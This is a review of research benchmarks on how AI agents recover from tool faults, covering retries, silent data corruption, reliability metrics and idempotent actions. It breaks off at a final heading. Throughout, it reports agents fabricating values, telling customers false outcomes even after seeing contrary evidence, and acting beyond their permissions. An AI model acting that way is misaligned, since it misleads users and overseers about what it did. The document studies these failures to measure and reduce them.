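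*ToolMisuseBench* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) combines success and the number of calls in one measure. *Budgeted success* at a budget of *b* calls is the share of all tasks that end in success after at most *b* calls. A run that succeeds after more than *b* calls counts as a failure, so retrying past the budget can't raise the score. Sigdel and Baral calculate the measure for budgets of 4, 8, 16 and 32 calls and summarize the four values as the area under the curve. Each task also has its own limits on steps, calls and retries, and a run ends as soon as the agent exceeds the retry limit. The tools are simulators that replay each task's faults exactly, so one agent can't outscore another by getting easier faults.

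Sigdel and Baral tried three agents on 1,000 test tasks. One followed fixed rules, one added automatic repair of malformed tool arguments, and one also checked its actions against a simple policy. None contained a language model, so the results don't show how well current agents recover, but they do show how the measures behave. All three agents succeeded on 25% of tasks, whether they were allowed 4 calls or 32. Every success must have come within four calls, so varying the budget in this range didn't distinguish the agents.

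In the same results, adding argument repair raised the reported recovery rate from 0 to 25% but left success at 25%. On tasks with a timeout, reported recovery rose from 0 to 50.2%, while success rose only from 49.9% to 50.2%. The rule-based agent had solved about half of the timeout tasks with no recoveries credited. Whatever the benchmark counts as a recovery, more recoveries brought little or no increase in success. A measure based on events during the run can improve with no benefit to the user, which is a good reason to define recovery by the task's outcome.

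Overall success could hardly have risen much in any case, because none of the three agents solved any task with an authorization fault or a rate limit. The overall 25% success rate is what one would get from a test set split evenly between those two faults, timeouts and schema drift. Sigdel and Baral suggest that agents need to change their plan when they meet either of the first two faults, since repeating or repairing the call gains little.

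### The best score an agent could get

When tools fail at random and the number of turns is limited, even a perfect agent fails some runs. Suppose each call works 80% of the time and the agent can make one call in each of ten turns. If a task needs five successful calls, an agent that retries after every failure finishes 99% of runs. If the task needs seven, it finishes 88%, and if it needs eight, 68%. A score of 65% would therefore be close to the maximum on the eight-call task but poor on the five-call one.

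*ResiliBench* (Ao, Min and colleagues, 2026) uses a base tool success rate of 80% and a limit of ten turns, and computes a reference plan for each task. It models the task as a *Markov decision process*, in which each action earns a reward and leads to different next states with certain probabilities, and looks for the plan with the highest expected success. The plan can account for how often tools fail, but not for which calls will fail in a particular run, because it would be unfair to compare an agent with a plan that had that information in advance.

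When this plan was added to the prompt, the average success rate across seven models from 2024 and 2025 was 62.1%, compared with 51.4% with only the basic task information. Asking the models to reason step by step did not help (50.8%). The 10.7-point gain from the plan is a rough estimate of what the models lose by planning badly. Some of the remaining 37.9% is due to bad luck with the tools, and some to bad execution of a good plan. To separate these causes, an evaluator would need to know how often a program that follows the plan exactly succeeds in the same simulator. Dividing an agent's success rate by that figure would give a score where 1 means "as good as possible under these faults".

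Ao and colleagues also gave the models plans with deliberate mistakes, such as missing steps or tools in the wrong order. With these plans, the models still averaged 54.3%, slightly better than with no plan, but the average hides a large difference between models. GPT-4o-mini dropped from 67.7% with the good plan to 62.2% with the flawed one, while Gemini-2.5-Flash dropped from 60.1% to 20.0%.

When graded against a reference plan, an agent earns the top grade, "full success", only if it runs all the tools correctly and in the proper sequence. An agent that gets around a broken tool in a way the plan doesn't include might deliver exactly what the user wanted and still miss that grade.

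### Repeating the same task

All the measures so far can be computed from a single run per task. *pass^k* is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. It falls as *k* grows, whereas *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, rises. An agent that solves 70% of tasks every time and never solves the rest has a pass^5 of 70%, while an agent with a 70% chance on every task in every run has a pass^5 of about 17%.

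A single-run score puts only loose limits on pass^k. The agent that scored 56% in the first example could have a pass^2 anywhere from about 31%, if every task has the same 56% chance of success, to 56%, if the agent always solves some tasks and never solves the others. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of business workflows, reports that outcomes varied across repeated attempts and that many failures happened because agents didn't recover from tool problems.

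When a test includes faults, the evaluator also has to decide whether to use the same faults in every run. If the faults stay the same, pass^k measures how consistently the agent handles them. If they change, an agent can lose a perfect record because one run had worse faults than the others, so pass^k measures the tools as well as the agent.

*ReliabilityBench* extends pass^k to a function *R*(*k*, *ε*, *λ*), where *ε* sets how heavily the test rewords the request and *λ* sets how often it injects faults. At *ε* = 0.1, the test swaps in synonyms, changes date formats and reorders the conditions. At *ε* = 0.2, it also paraphrases, adds irrelevant details and inserts corrections partway through. At *λ* = 0.2, about 17.5% of calls meet a fault. Half of these faults are timeouts or rate limits, and the rest are partial replies, changed schemas or stale data. The paper calls the values of *R*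 across *k*, *ε* and *λ* a reliability surface. This surface could reveal that an agent copes with rewording and with faults but not with both at once, which separate tests would miss.

The published experiment covers a small part of the surface, with 20 tasks, two runs each, three levels of rewording and two fault levels. The paper defines a summary score, the "surface volume", as an integral over *ε* and *λ* from 0 to 1. The experiment didn't measure most of that range, so the volumes the paper reports can't be that integral.

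Its main result is that Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 96.88% with the original wording to 88.12% at *ε* = 0.2. The abstract labels the first figure pass@1, while the caption to the plotted surface labels it pass^2 without faults. It must be ordinary single-run success, averaged over runs with and without faults. The model made 160 runs at each level of rewording (20 tasks, two agent designs, two fault levels, two repeats), and 155 out of 160 is 96.88%. No whole number of successes out of 80 gives that percentage, which rules out both the 80 pairs of runs and the 80 fault-free runs as its basis.

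The two agent designs were ReAct, which alternates written reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reviews its failures and revises its approach. By the same arithmetic, ReAct succeeded in 78 of 80 runs with the original wording and Reflexion in 77. With the heaviest rewording tested, ReAct succeeded in 72 and Reflexion in 69. Raising *λ* from 0 to 0.2 lowered ReAct's success rate by 7.5% and Reflexion's by 10.0%. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults (80.9%) and made 1.2 additional calls per fault. Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52 (67.3%) and made 1.8 additional calls per fault.

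*ReliabilityBench* suggests that self-reflection may make the effects of faults worse. The 14-point gap in recovery rates is consistent with this, but it is based on too few faults to be sure. Treating each fault as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about −3 to 31 points. The fault counts in the paper's comparison of fault types include explicit errors but not altered data, according to a note. If the recovery figures follow the same rule, accepting half a table as complete would not lower an agent's recovery rate.

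Results differed even less between fault types. Under rate limits alone, which the paper ranks as the most damaging fault, 75 of 80 runs succeeded, compared with 77 of 80 under the mixture. The paper also advises readers who see 90% on a benchmark to expect 70–80% in production, but this advice is based entirely on simulated tasks.

### Near-perfect fault scores in the Princeton study

The study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton is much larger. It tests 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, dating from March 2024 to May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In tau-bench, agents serve simulated airline customers and change records in a database. The team used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. They ran every task five times to measure consistency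 and used five rephrasings of each request.

Most models scored near the maximum under faults but differed widely under rephrasing. The team calls this pattern counterintuitive, but the details of the injector suggest a less surprising explanation.

The injector selects each call for a fault with probability 0.2. According to the written description, the agent may retry up to three times. In the published pseudocode, the injector retries instead. It lets the real call through with a probability of 30% on the first attempt, 50% on the second and 70% on the third, and returns a fault only if all three attempts fail. That happens for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 10.5% of the selected calls, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, only about 2% of all calls returned a fault to the agent.

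At that rate, a run of ten calls has a 19% chance of exposure. An agent that failed every exposed run would still have a ratio of about 0.81, and one that lost half of its usual successes in exposed runs would have a ratio of about 0.90. On runs of five calls, even the agent that always failed when exposed would have a ratio of 0.90, so a ratio near 1 would be weak evidence of skill at recovery.

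Rephrasing, by contrast, affects every run. If a model lost a fifth of its usual successes when it met a fault and a fifth when it met a rephrased request, it would score 0.80 for prompt robustness but about 0.96 for fault robustness on ten-call runs. Some of the difference between prompt and fault robustness could therefore come from exposure alone. The team could check this by counting the faults that reached each agent and calculating a recovery rate for the runs that met a fault.

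All the models received rephrased requests, so exposure does not explain the differences between them under rephrasing. Most of the leading models lost little accuracy on tau-bench, but several lost a lot on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that a customer-service request leads to a small set of valid tool calls however the customer words it, whereas a small misreading of a GAIA question can lead the agent to run a different search. GPT-4o wrote the rephrasings, with typos and abbreviations to imitate real users, and some may have changed the task slightly. One published example turns "the capital city of the country where the Eiffel Tower is located" into "the capital city where eiffel tower is".

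The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, predictability (how well the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and robustness. Fault robustness is one of three parts of robustness, so it contributes a ninth of the total. Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of (2*s* − 1)², where *s* is the share of a task's runs that succeed. An agent that always fails a task therefore scores 1, the maximum, for consistency on it. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time averages 0.2 on this measure, although its score would approach 0 with more runs. The team found that overall reliability improved only slightly over 24 months of model releases. Given how the score is calculated, that result is weak evidence about whether agents got better at recovering from faults.

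The team acknowledges that it tested one scaffold per benchmark and that others could give quite different results. It also set the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero wherever a model allowed it. This may make agents look more consistent than they would be in use.

The injector's mix of faults further limits the result. Timeouts, server errors, rate limits and network failures make up 90% of the injected faults, and truncated, malformed and empty replies make up the other 10%. If the pseudocode is accurate, agents received such replies in about 0.2% of calls.

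## Faults that look like valid results

Half of a sales table looks complete to an agent that doesn't compare it with anything else. The Princeton injector rarely returned silent faults like this, so the near-perfect scores in that study are little evidence of how well agents handle them. Researchers who focus on silent faults report much lower scores, but how much lower depends heavily on the test setup.

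### Noticing, diagnosing and responding

An agent that receives only half of a table has to notice that something is wrong (*detection*), work out what it is (*diagnosis*) and act on it (*response*) to get the right total. For example, it might notice that the reply has 100 rows when a separate count gives 200, find that the server splits long tables into pages and sent only the first, and request the second. An agent that notices the missing rows but attributes them to a temporary error will repeat its request and get the same 100 rows.

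A final score combines these abilities, so agents with different weaknesses can get the same score. Suppose one agent notices 50% of faults, correctly diagnoses 90% of those, and responds well to 90% of the ones it has diagnosed. It recovers from about 40% of faults. So does an agent that notices 90% of faults and correctly diagnoses only half of those, if it responds equally well to the ones it has diagnosed. The first agent needs to check its tools' results more often, while the second needs to know more about how its tools fail.

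*When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) similarly points out that a wrong answer can have different causes. The agent may have accepted the first reply, checked it against a second source that was also wrong, or found the correct value and still chosen the wrong one. The paper also notes that repeating the query is hard to beat when only one reply is wrong, so an agent that only does this will look as good as one that verifies its results. Repeating the query no longer helps if the evaluator corrupts the later replies too.

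Kraishan scored the stages separately for three models trained to reason at length before answering and for sibling models without that training. The reasoning models noticed problems 9.3 percentage points less often but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. The two groups' recovery rates did not differ detectably, so a single recovery score would have hidden both differences.

Kraishan's measure of recovery also misses some silent failures. A run counts as recovered if the simulated environment ends in the same state as in the model's own fault-free run. The silent fault changes only the value the tool returns, not the underlying data. If an agent reads a wrong balance and repeats it to the user, it changes nothing in the environment, so the run can still count as recovered. This may partly explain why silent corruption did not clearly lower recovery in that experiment.

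Agents sometimes notice a problem but fail to act on it. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) describes tests in which 14 models received plausible but wrong results from a web search, a second language model or a program that runs code. On average, the models adopted the wrong search results 68.0% of the time. They sometimes questioned a result in their written reasoning and even stated the correct answer, but they still passed the wrong content to the user and rarely mentioned the conflict.

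The software between the tool and the agent can also determine whether a fault is silent. Suppose the database server marks its reply "page 1 of 2" and the scaffold drops that mark before adding the rows to the prompt. The server worked correctly, but the agent sees only the first page of rows and no warning. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of a tool collection called ToolUniverse, therefore treats silent failure as a property of the whole chain from agent to tool. It recommends passing a tool's known limitations along that chain, which would make some silent faults explicit without changing the model.

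### Silent and explicit faults on the same tasks

ToolMaze, the benchmark by Zhu and colleagues, allows a direct comparison of silent and explicit faults. Each of its 400 tasks starts as a graph of tool calls, where an arrow from one call to another means that the second needs the first's output. Language models assemble the graphs from 270 simulated tools and then write a matching user request for each one. Because the graph comes first, the researchers can list every sequence of calls that completes the task. For example, an agent asked for a share price in euros might use either one tool that returns the price in euros or two tools that fetch a dollar price and convert it. A quarter of the tasks have only one valid sequence, half have two, and the most complex quarter average six.

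The researchers run each task with working tools and then with four kinds of fault, each either explicit or silent and either transient or permanent. An explicit fault returns a message such as "Service Temporarily Unavailable" or "Tool Permanently Removed". A silent fault returns correctly formatted data with wrong content, such as a negative price or the weather for another city. Transient faults affect only the first call.

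Zhu and colleagues count a recovery when the agent gets past a transient fault by retrying, takes another valid route, or stops because a permanent fault has left none. They count the recovery even if the agent later fails the task for another reason, so their recovery rate can be higher than the success rate in the same runs.

They report that recovery falls "by around 37%" when faults are silent. This figure is in percentage points, since they calculate it by subtracting one recovery rate from the other. The averages below cover nine models, all warned that tools might fail.

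| Persistence | Recovery, explicit fault | Recovery, silent fault | Drop in points | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transient | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 | 66% |
| Permanent | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 | 54% |
| Average of both | 59.8% | 22.6% | 37.2 | 62% |

In relative terms, agents lost about 62% of their recoveries, so a reader who takes "37%" as a proportion would think the loss was much smaller than it was. The drop was also larger without the warning, at least for some models. Without it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro recovered from 84.7% of explicit transient faults and 12.4% of silent ones, compared with 90.4% and 29.0% with it.

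The researchers told the model that wrote the corrupted replies to make these silent faults detectable by common sense and obvious to a human or an AI. For example, one type of corruption gives a total count of 10 above a list of two items. A sales table cut in half, with no total count, contains no such contradiction, so agents could well do worse on it than the results table suggests.

### What a warning changes

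Zhu and colleagues ran every faulted task with two prompts. The standard prompt doesn't mention faults, while the other says that tools may sometimes fail or return unexpected data. With the second prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate under silent transient faults rose from 6.75% to 43.25%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's rose from 12.0% to 25.5%, but MiniMax-M2.7's barely changed, from 9.5% to 9.25%.

A silent transient fault disappears on the second call, so Gemini had to treat the first reply as suspect and call again. It could evidently recognise many of the corrupted replies but seldom did so without a prompt. The 6.75% therefore mostly measures whether the agent checks a result unprompted, while the 43.25% is closer to measuring whether it can find the problem when it looks. Fault-injection studies often claim to test how agents handle the unexpected, and the 6.75% is the relevant figure for that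 claim.

However, the second prompt contains more than a warning. It tells the agent to check that fields are present and values are reasonable. It also says that different combinations of tools may work, and that the agent should stop and report the problem if none do. The standard prompt doesn't mention stopping and tells agents to complete every part of the task. When a permanent fault blocks the only route, ToolMaze accepts only stopping as correct. On such tasks, Gemini's success under explicit permanent faults rose from 9% to 60% with the second prompt. Gemini could already notice error messages without help, so this gain must come mainly from a change in how it responded to them.

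Prompts had less effect in two other experiments. When Kraishan added a line asking agents to check each result, they did not detect more faults. Kaynar and colleagues told agents to report unavailable data and never make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3% to 13.7% across all faults, but when the tool returned partial data, it was 38% before and 40% after. The clues available in the replies probably explain much of the difference. A careful reader can find the contradiction in most of ToolMaze's corrupted replies, but there may be none in half a table or in a number that Kraishan's injector has changed by 20 to 60%. When a reply contains no contradiction, the agent needs a second source to detect the fault.

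A developer can put a permanent warning in an agent's instructions, so testing an agent with a warning can be realistic. The agent still doesn't know which reply will be wrong. A warned agent might also reject many valid results, but the ToolMaze experiment can't show the size of this drawback because Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in runs that contained a fault.

When faults are rare, most of an agent's flags can be false even if it seldom flags a sound reply. Suppose one reply in a thousand is silently wrong, and an agent flags 60% of the wrong replies and 1% of the sound ones. About 94% of its flags will then be false. This is acceptable if a flag leads only to a second query, but not if the agent abandons the task each time.

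*ToolFailBench* (Soni, 2026) tested the opposite problem. In 750 tasks from fields such as finance and medicine, the tool returned a value that contradicted what a model had probably memorised, and the agent was supposed to use the returned value. The best of 19 models, Grok-4.3, did so in 86.33% of tasks. Most of its failures came from not calling the tool, and it ignored a returned value in only 1.74% of tasks. An agent that rejected every surprising result would do better on ToolMaze's silent faults but badly on *ToolFailBench*, so a surprising result is worth checking but isn't necessarily wrong.

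### Made-up answers and half-complete data

ToolMaze agents work with simulated tools. Kaynar and colleagues built RetryRealistic, which instead gives agents real files and databases and a small web server on the same machine. Each of its 30 tasks has a known answer and a designed way around the fault. Three of its nine fault types (timeouts, network errors and locked databases) are transient, and each retry has a 50% chance of clearing the fault. The other six persist. Four models made 2,100 runs under these faults.

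The researchers sort each final answer into one of three groups. It is *correct* if it matches the known answer, *fabricated* if it asserts a wrong or unsupported value, and an *honest failure* if it reports that the data are unavailable. The last group also includes runs that end without an answer, so it is broader than its name suggests. Across the four models, correct answers ranged from 18.9% to 67.6% of faulted runs, and fabrications from 5.5% to 25.9%.

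The team also tried labelling how each run went wrong, for example by repeating a failed call or drifting away from the task. Two language models acting as judges chose the same behaviour label on only 67% of 216 runs (a Cohen's kappa of 0.58), but they agreed on 94% (a kappa of 0.91) when sorting the same runs into the three outcome groups. A judge sorts outcomes by comparing the final answer with a known value, whereas labelling behaviour requires deciding which problem mattered most in a run that may contain a repeated call, a drift from the task and a fabrication. High agreement doesn't prove that the outcome grades are right, since both judges were Claude models and might make the same mistakes, though a known answer leaves less room for them.

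The type of fault strongly affected what agents did. The table shows four of the nine types, averaged over the four models.

| Fault | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |

The 38.3% rate probably understates how often partial data leads to fabrication, because it includes runs in which the fault never fired or changed nothing. If all the fabrications came from the 223 runs in which the fault altered the reply, the rate in those runs would be about 56%.

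Kaynar and colleagues conclude that how agents fail depends more on the fault type than on the model. This conclusion relies heavily on the partial-data fault. Across the other eight faults, fabrication rates range from 6.1% to 16.4%, a narrower range than across the four models.

A second experiment gives better evidence that the content of the reply matters, because it changed only what the tool returned and kept the task, the tool and the timing of the fault the same. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs when they received partial data, in 19.8% when they received a valid but empty result, and in 16.0% when they received a denial. Honest failures stayed between 23% and 25% in all three conditions. Correct answers rose from 42.0% with partial data to 60.5% with a denial, which gave agents a reason to look elsewhere. The effect differed between models. DeepSeek's fabrication rate fell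 from 25% with partial data to zero with a denial, while Llama-3.1-8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

On persistent faults, agents that repeated a visibly failing call at most once fabricated answers in 20.7% of runs, compared with 7.0% for agents that repeated it three times or more. These figures aren't evidence that retrying prevents fabrication. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers count retries. A call that returns half a table doesn't visibly fail, so most runs with partial data count as low-retry and raise that group's fabrication rate. When the fault was an explicit denial, fabrication stayed between 11% and 15% however often agents retried.

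Agents rarely questioned partial data. When a reply was partial or malformed, they repeated the call at most once in 554 of 609 runs. Kaynar and colleagues use the term *silent ingestion* for accepting faulty data when it first arrives and building an answer on it. Repeating the call would have returned the same faulty data, so these agents needed another source.

The team then added a second, stronger model to supervise the agent after an error appears, and programs to check the final answer. The programs look for the answer's main values in the tools' outputs and recalculate sums and averages from the rows the agent retrieved. If the values don't match, the agent gets one chance to revise. Correct answers rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, and fabrications fell from 17.3% to 10.8%. Some of the gain may come from the stronger model's advice, since its instructions include a recovery strategy for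 each class of fault.

The monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%. In the sales example, 32,000 is the correct sum of the rows the agent received, so recalculating it gives the same wrong answer. The supervising model also acts only after an error appears, and the monitor never acted in 224 of the 324 partial-data runs. A check would need information from outside the reply, such as a separate row count, to catch the mistake.

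Kaynar and colleagues also tested the agents without step-by-step reasoning. Correct answers stayed at about 45.5%, but fabrications rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, which suggests that reasoning helps agents avoid using faulty data. This seems to conflict with Kraishan's finding that reasoning models notice fewer problems, but Kaynar and colleagues compared the same agents with and without reasoning, while Kraishan compared differently trained versions of a model. Kraishan's judge also labeled agents by what they said after the tool's reply, so a model that noticed a problem in private reasoning but didn't mention it may have been counted as not noticing.

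### Whether the evidence arrived in time

*SSCBench* records when the agent in each run first uses the affected fact, in a message or an action, and when it has seen enough evidence to refute the false version. This separates agents that ignored contrary evidence from agents that had not yet seen it. In *SSCBench*, a run *adopts* the fault if the agent treats the false version as true.

In the paper's main example, an airline customer asks for a different flight. The tool reports success but leaves the reservation unchanged. Two runs might then continue as follows.

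| Step | Run A | Run B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tool falsely reports success | The tool falsely reports success |
| 2 | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed | The agent reads the reservation and sees the old flight |
| 3 | The agent reads the reservation and sees the old flight | The agent tells the customer that the flight has changed |

Both agents make the same false statement, but only the agent in run B had the evidence at the time. A rule to read the reservation before replying would have given the agent in run A that evidence. It wouldn't have helped in run B, where the agent had already read the reservation and disregarded what it saw.

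The researchers tested this fault in 141 runs with five models, and the agent adopted the false claim in 101 of them. In 57 of those 101 runs, the agent never saw the unchanged reservation. It did see the reservation in the other 44, but only 17 of those times before it first used the false claim. The data therefore support saying that the agent ignored the evidence in 17 runs, not in 44 or 101.

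In the same data, agents saw the unchanged reservation in time in 57 of the 141 runs, and in 40 of those they did not adopt the fault. They adopted it in all 84 runs where they did not see the reservation in time. The researchers caution that such comparisons don't establish cause, because each agent decides for itself whether to look. In an experiment, they also removed a cue that encouraged agents to reread the reservation. The number that reread it fell from 61 of 115 to 18, and the number that adopted the fault rose from 76 to all 115.

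Agents don't always notice a fault, even when they have seen the evidence of it. Another fault moved the return date of a round trip earlier, so that it conflicted with the outbound flight in the same reply. All 149 runs adopted the wrong date. The agents could have found the contradiction before they used the date, but only by comparing two fields. A contradiction is much plainer when a change is reported but the reservation hasn't changed.

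Agents that saw the evidence late often changed their position. In the flight-change test, 26 of the 27 late runs no longer supported the false claim at the end, compared with 3 of the 17 that had seen the evidence in time and still adopted the fault. The 17 are an unusual group because all of them had already disregarded the evidence once. Withdrawing a claim doesn't undo its consequences. A customer who has left the conversation may still expect to be on the new flight.

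Automated judges have difficulty making these distinctions. One language-model judge was given a description of how each fault could be refuted, but it identified the exact step at which an agent first relied on the false fact in only 49% of the relevant runs. It also reported that the agent had adopted the false fact in 16 of 20 faulted runs where the agent had not. It seems to have detected the fault in the record and attributed it to the agent. Kaynar and colleagues similarly found it easier to judge an outcome than the behaviour that led to it.

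### Why some studies find near-perfect scores and others find collapse

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored very differently on the same ToolMaze tasks depending on the test design. With the warning and explicit transient faults, it completed 75.5% of tasks, compared with 76.25% when the tools worked, a ratio of 0.99. Without the warning and with silent transient faults, it completed 5.75%, compared with 77.0% when the tools worked, a ratio of 0.07.

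The studies differ in the same ways, and also in what they measure.

| Study | Fault | Does a retry clear it? | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabanser and colleagues | Mostly error messages | Usually | Faulted accuracy divided by clean accuracy | Near 1 for most models |
| Zhu and colleagues | Error messages | Always | Recovery rate, with a warning | 81% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Obviously wrong data | Never | Recovery rate, with a warning | 18% |
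| Kaynar and colleagues | Partial data | Never | Correct answers | 40% |
| Kraishan | Plausible wrong values | Always | Same final state as a clean run | Within ordinary variation |

Permanent faults are harder to recover from than temporary ones, even when agents can see them. In ToolMaze, average recovery from explicit faults fell from 81% to 38% when the faults were permanent, because retrying no longer worked. MCP-Injector's low scores are an extreme case of this effect, because its permanent faults affect every tool at once.

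A study's choice of measure can hide or exaggerate a problem. In the Princeton study, few faults may have reached the agents, and Kraishan's comparison of final states can miss a wrong statement to the user. ToolMaze counts a run as a failure if the agent carries on after a permanent fault has blocked the only route. Readers can't tell which of these applies from the labels "robustness" and "recovery" alone.

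Differences between models explain less. Two of the four models Kaynar and colleagues tested were Llama models from 2024, and these did much worse than the other two. But newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also did very badly in ToolMaze when the faults were silent and the prompt gave no warning.

The studies also disagree about whether larger models cope better. The larger Llama model did better in RetryRealistic, but its lead may partly reflect greater skill at the tasks. MCP-Injector measured the share of fault-free performance that each model kept and found no clear advantage for larger models.

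Zhu and colleagues report clean success and recovery for six models with published weights. In their fitted trends, clean success rises by 17.85 points for every tenfold increase in size, and recovery by 4.88. They conclude that recovery improves more slowly with scale. But the six models come from four developers, so the comparison mixes size with differences in training. Two of the models belong to the Qwen3.5 family, one about eleven times the size of the other. The larger one's clean success was 0.5 points higher in one set of runs and 6.5 in another, far less than the fitted 17.85. Most of the trend in clean success must therefore come from differences between families, and six models are too few to separate those differences from the effect of size.

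A test without a warning can also hide differences between models. Under silent transient faults with the standard prompt, Gemini 3.1 Pro, the smaller Qwen3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each completed 5% to 7% of tasks. With the warning, Gemini completed 43.25%, Claude 27.75% and Qwen 7.5%. The standard prompt hid the stronger models' advantage because none of the three checked results often enough for their other abilities to matter.

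Size alone doesn't determine how often a model checks, either. In the flight-change test, DeepSeek's smaller Flash model read the reservation in time in 25 of 30 runs, while the larger V4 Pro never did in 30 runs. Models of similar size can also differ sharply. Soni found that, on questions that needed no tool, Llama-3.1-70B called one 78% of the time and Qwen2.5-72B never did.

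## What counts as an acceptable ending

An agent that has noticed a fault still has to end the run somehow. Suppose a customer returns one item from a $120 order and the shop owes them $40. An agent asks the payment company to refund the $40. The company does so, but its confirmation never arrives, so the agent sees only a timeout. The run could end in at least six ways.

| Ending | What the agent does after the timeout | What it leaves behind |
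|---|---|---|
| Correct finish | Finds the refund in the payment records and tells the customer | One refund and a true report |
| Finish with a duplicate | Sends the request again | Two refunds, $80 in all |
| Truthful stop | Reports that it can't tell whether the refund went through | One refund, which somebody still has to confirm |
| Request for help | Asks a colleague to check the payment records | One refund and a few minutes of the colleague's time |
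| Fabrication | Invents a confirmation number | One refund and a useless reference |
| Finish beyond its permissions | Pays the customer from an account it had no authority to use | Two payments and a breach of the shop's rules |

The customer has at least $40 in all six cases, so a test that checked only this would pass every one of them. If the request had never reached the payment company, the agent would have seen the same timeout. A truthful stop would be as sensible as before if the agent had no way to look up refunds, but the test would fail it because the customer would not have the $40. Finishing the task is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for good recovery.

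When an agent stops, its report is truthful only if it matches what the agent knows. If the agent reports that a $40 refund failed when it actually went through, a colleague may send another $40. An agent that doesn't know the outcome should say so and recommend that someone check before resending the refund.

Published metrics often merge these endings. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Lewandowska counts a recovery if, for instance, the agent identifies the fault and takes a plausible next action, so resending the refund could count. The paper's "unrecoverable failures" are infinite loops, crashes and nonsensical output. With faults injected into 30% of calls, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded on 68.9% of tasks and failed unrecoverably on 18.3%. If those groups don't overlap, about 13% of tasks ended another way, and the metrics don't distinguish cases where the agent made something up from cases where it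 admitted it was stuck.

Checking the final state more strictly would catch the second refund, but it can still miss bad decisions that happened to turn out well. In *Near-Miss*, Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents in simulated airline customer service had enough information before they changed anything. In 8–17% of the runs with such changes, they did not, even though the final state was correct. Similarly, an agent that never checks whether a customer is entitled to a refund will be right whenever the customer happens to be entitled. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (2026) describes a different gap, in which an agent books a trip on a €1,500 budget and each booking succeeds, but together the bookings break the rules of the task.

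### Repeating a request safely

The timeout in the refund case could mean that the request never arrived, that the company made the refund but its reply got lost, or that the company is still processing the request. Resending is right in the first case but leads to a second refund in the other two.

A request is *idempotent* if repeating it has no further effect. Setting a customer's address to a given value is idempotent, but adding $40 to an account isn't. A payment company can easily refuse to refund a whole order twice, but two partial refunds of $40 on a $120 order both look legitimate. Developers can make a refund request safe to repeat with an *idempotency key*, a label that the sender attaches to the request. The company stores the key with the result, and if the same key arrives again, it returns the stored result instead of paying again.

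The sender also needs an *action ledger*, a lasting record of what it is about to do and what it knows it has done, so that a crash doesn't erase the key. *Reconciliation* means checking the true state of the target system and correcting the ledger to match. In the refund case, the three work together as follows:

1. The software writes "refund $40, key R-7, in progress" in the ledger.
2. It sends the request with the key R-7.
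3. The confirmation doesn't arrive, or the software crashes.
4. The software asks the payment company what happened to R-7.
5. If the company has made the refund, the software marks the entry as complete. If the company has no record of R-7, the software sends the request again with the same key. If the company can't say, the entry stays open and a person has to look into it.

The software has to reuse the key in step 5 because "no record" may only mean that the first request is still on its way. The payment company also has to honour the key. *Authority at Commit Time* (2026), which describes a similar ledger, does not assume that outside systems will do this.

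### Interrupted actions in a controlled runtime

*Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) measured what these mechanisms contribute in a fault-injection study run in November 2026. The study tested an agent *runtime*, the part of the scaffold that carries out the model's tool calls. This runtime could add an alert, update a support ticket or move a case from one state to the next. Xu compared a full version, which had a ledger, keys and reconciliation, with three simpler versions that had none of these, and with versions that each lacked one part of the full design. Xu counted the actual effects using a separate record at the target.

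In 200 pairs of runs with either a crash just after the action or a repeated request, the full version never repeated an action, while each of the simpler versions did so in 117. In a follow-up with lost or delayed replies, the full version repeated an action in 0 of 100 cases and the simpler versions in 66 of 100. The simpler versions repeated every alert and ticket update there but no change of case state, because the target rejected a second request once the state had changed. The count also includes ticket updates that wrote the same value twice, so not every repeat would have caused harm.

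Xu then switched off only reconciliation. The runtime still repeated no actions, but in all 100 runs where it crashed just after acting, it could not determine whether the action had happened. With reconciliation, it could determine this every time. Removing the ledger and its related safeguards cut successful recoveries from 300 to 200 out of 300. Xu concludes that suppressing duplicates is different from recovering.

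The 100 out of 100 result partly follows from the runtime's design. When Xu's runtime receives a repeated request for an unfinished action, it reports the action as ambiguous. It could instead resend the request with the same key and read the reply, which would show whether the action took effect if the target returns stored results. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) resolves an "outcome unknown" state this way, or by a query with the same identifier. Keys can therefore support recovery too, if the runtime uses the reply.

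The full version was also roughly one-seventh as fast as the simplest one. It handled about 42 operations a second on Linux, compared with 319, and 3 on Windows, compared with 21. It marked an action as complete only after saving a record of the evidence, and when Xu made that save fail, 75 of 100 actions stayed unresolved. In 25 comparisons, both versions carried out the action exactly once, but only the simplest marked it as finished. A customer would see no difference, but staff reading the ledger would think the refund was still open.

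The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, though Xu says a later version with more authors has been submitted to a journal. Xu recorded 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases and replayed them in every version of the runtime, so the study tests the runtime rather than a model's judgement. Xu also built both the target and the simpler versions. The simpler versions could not recover from a crash, so some of their failures were certain from the start.

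### What models do when the reply is missing

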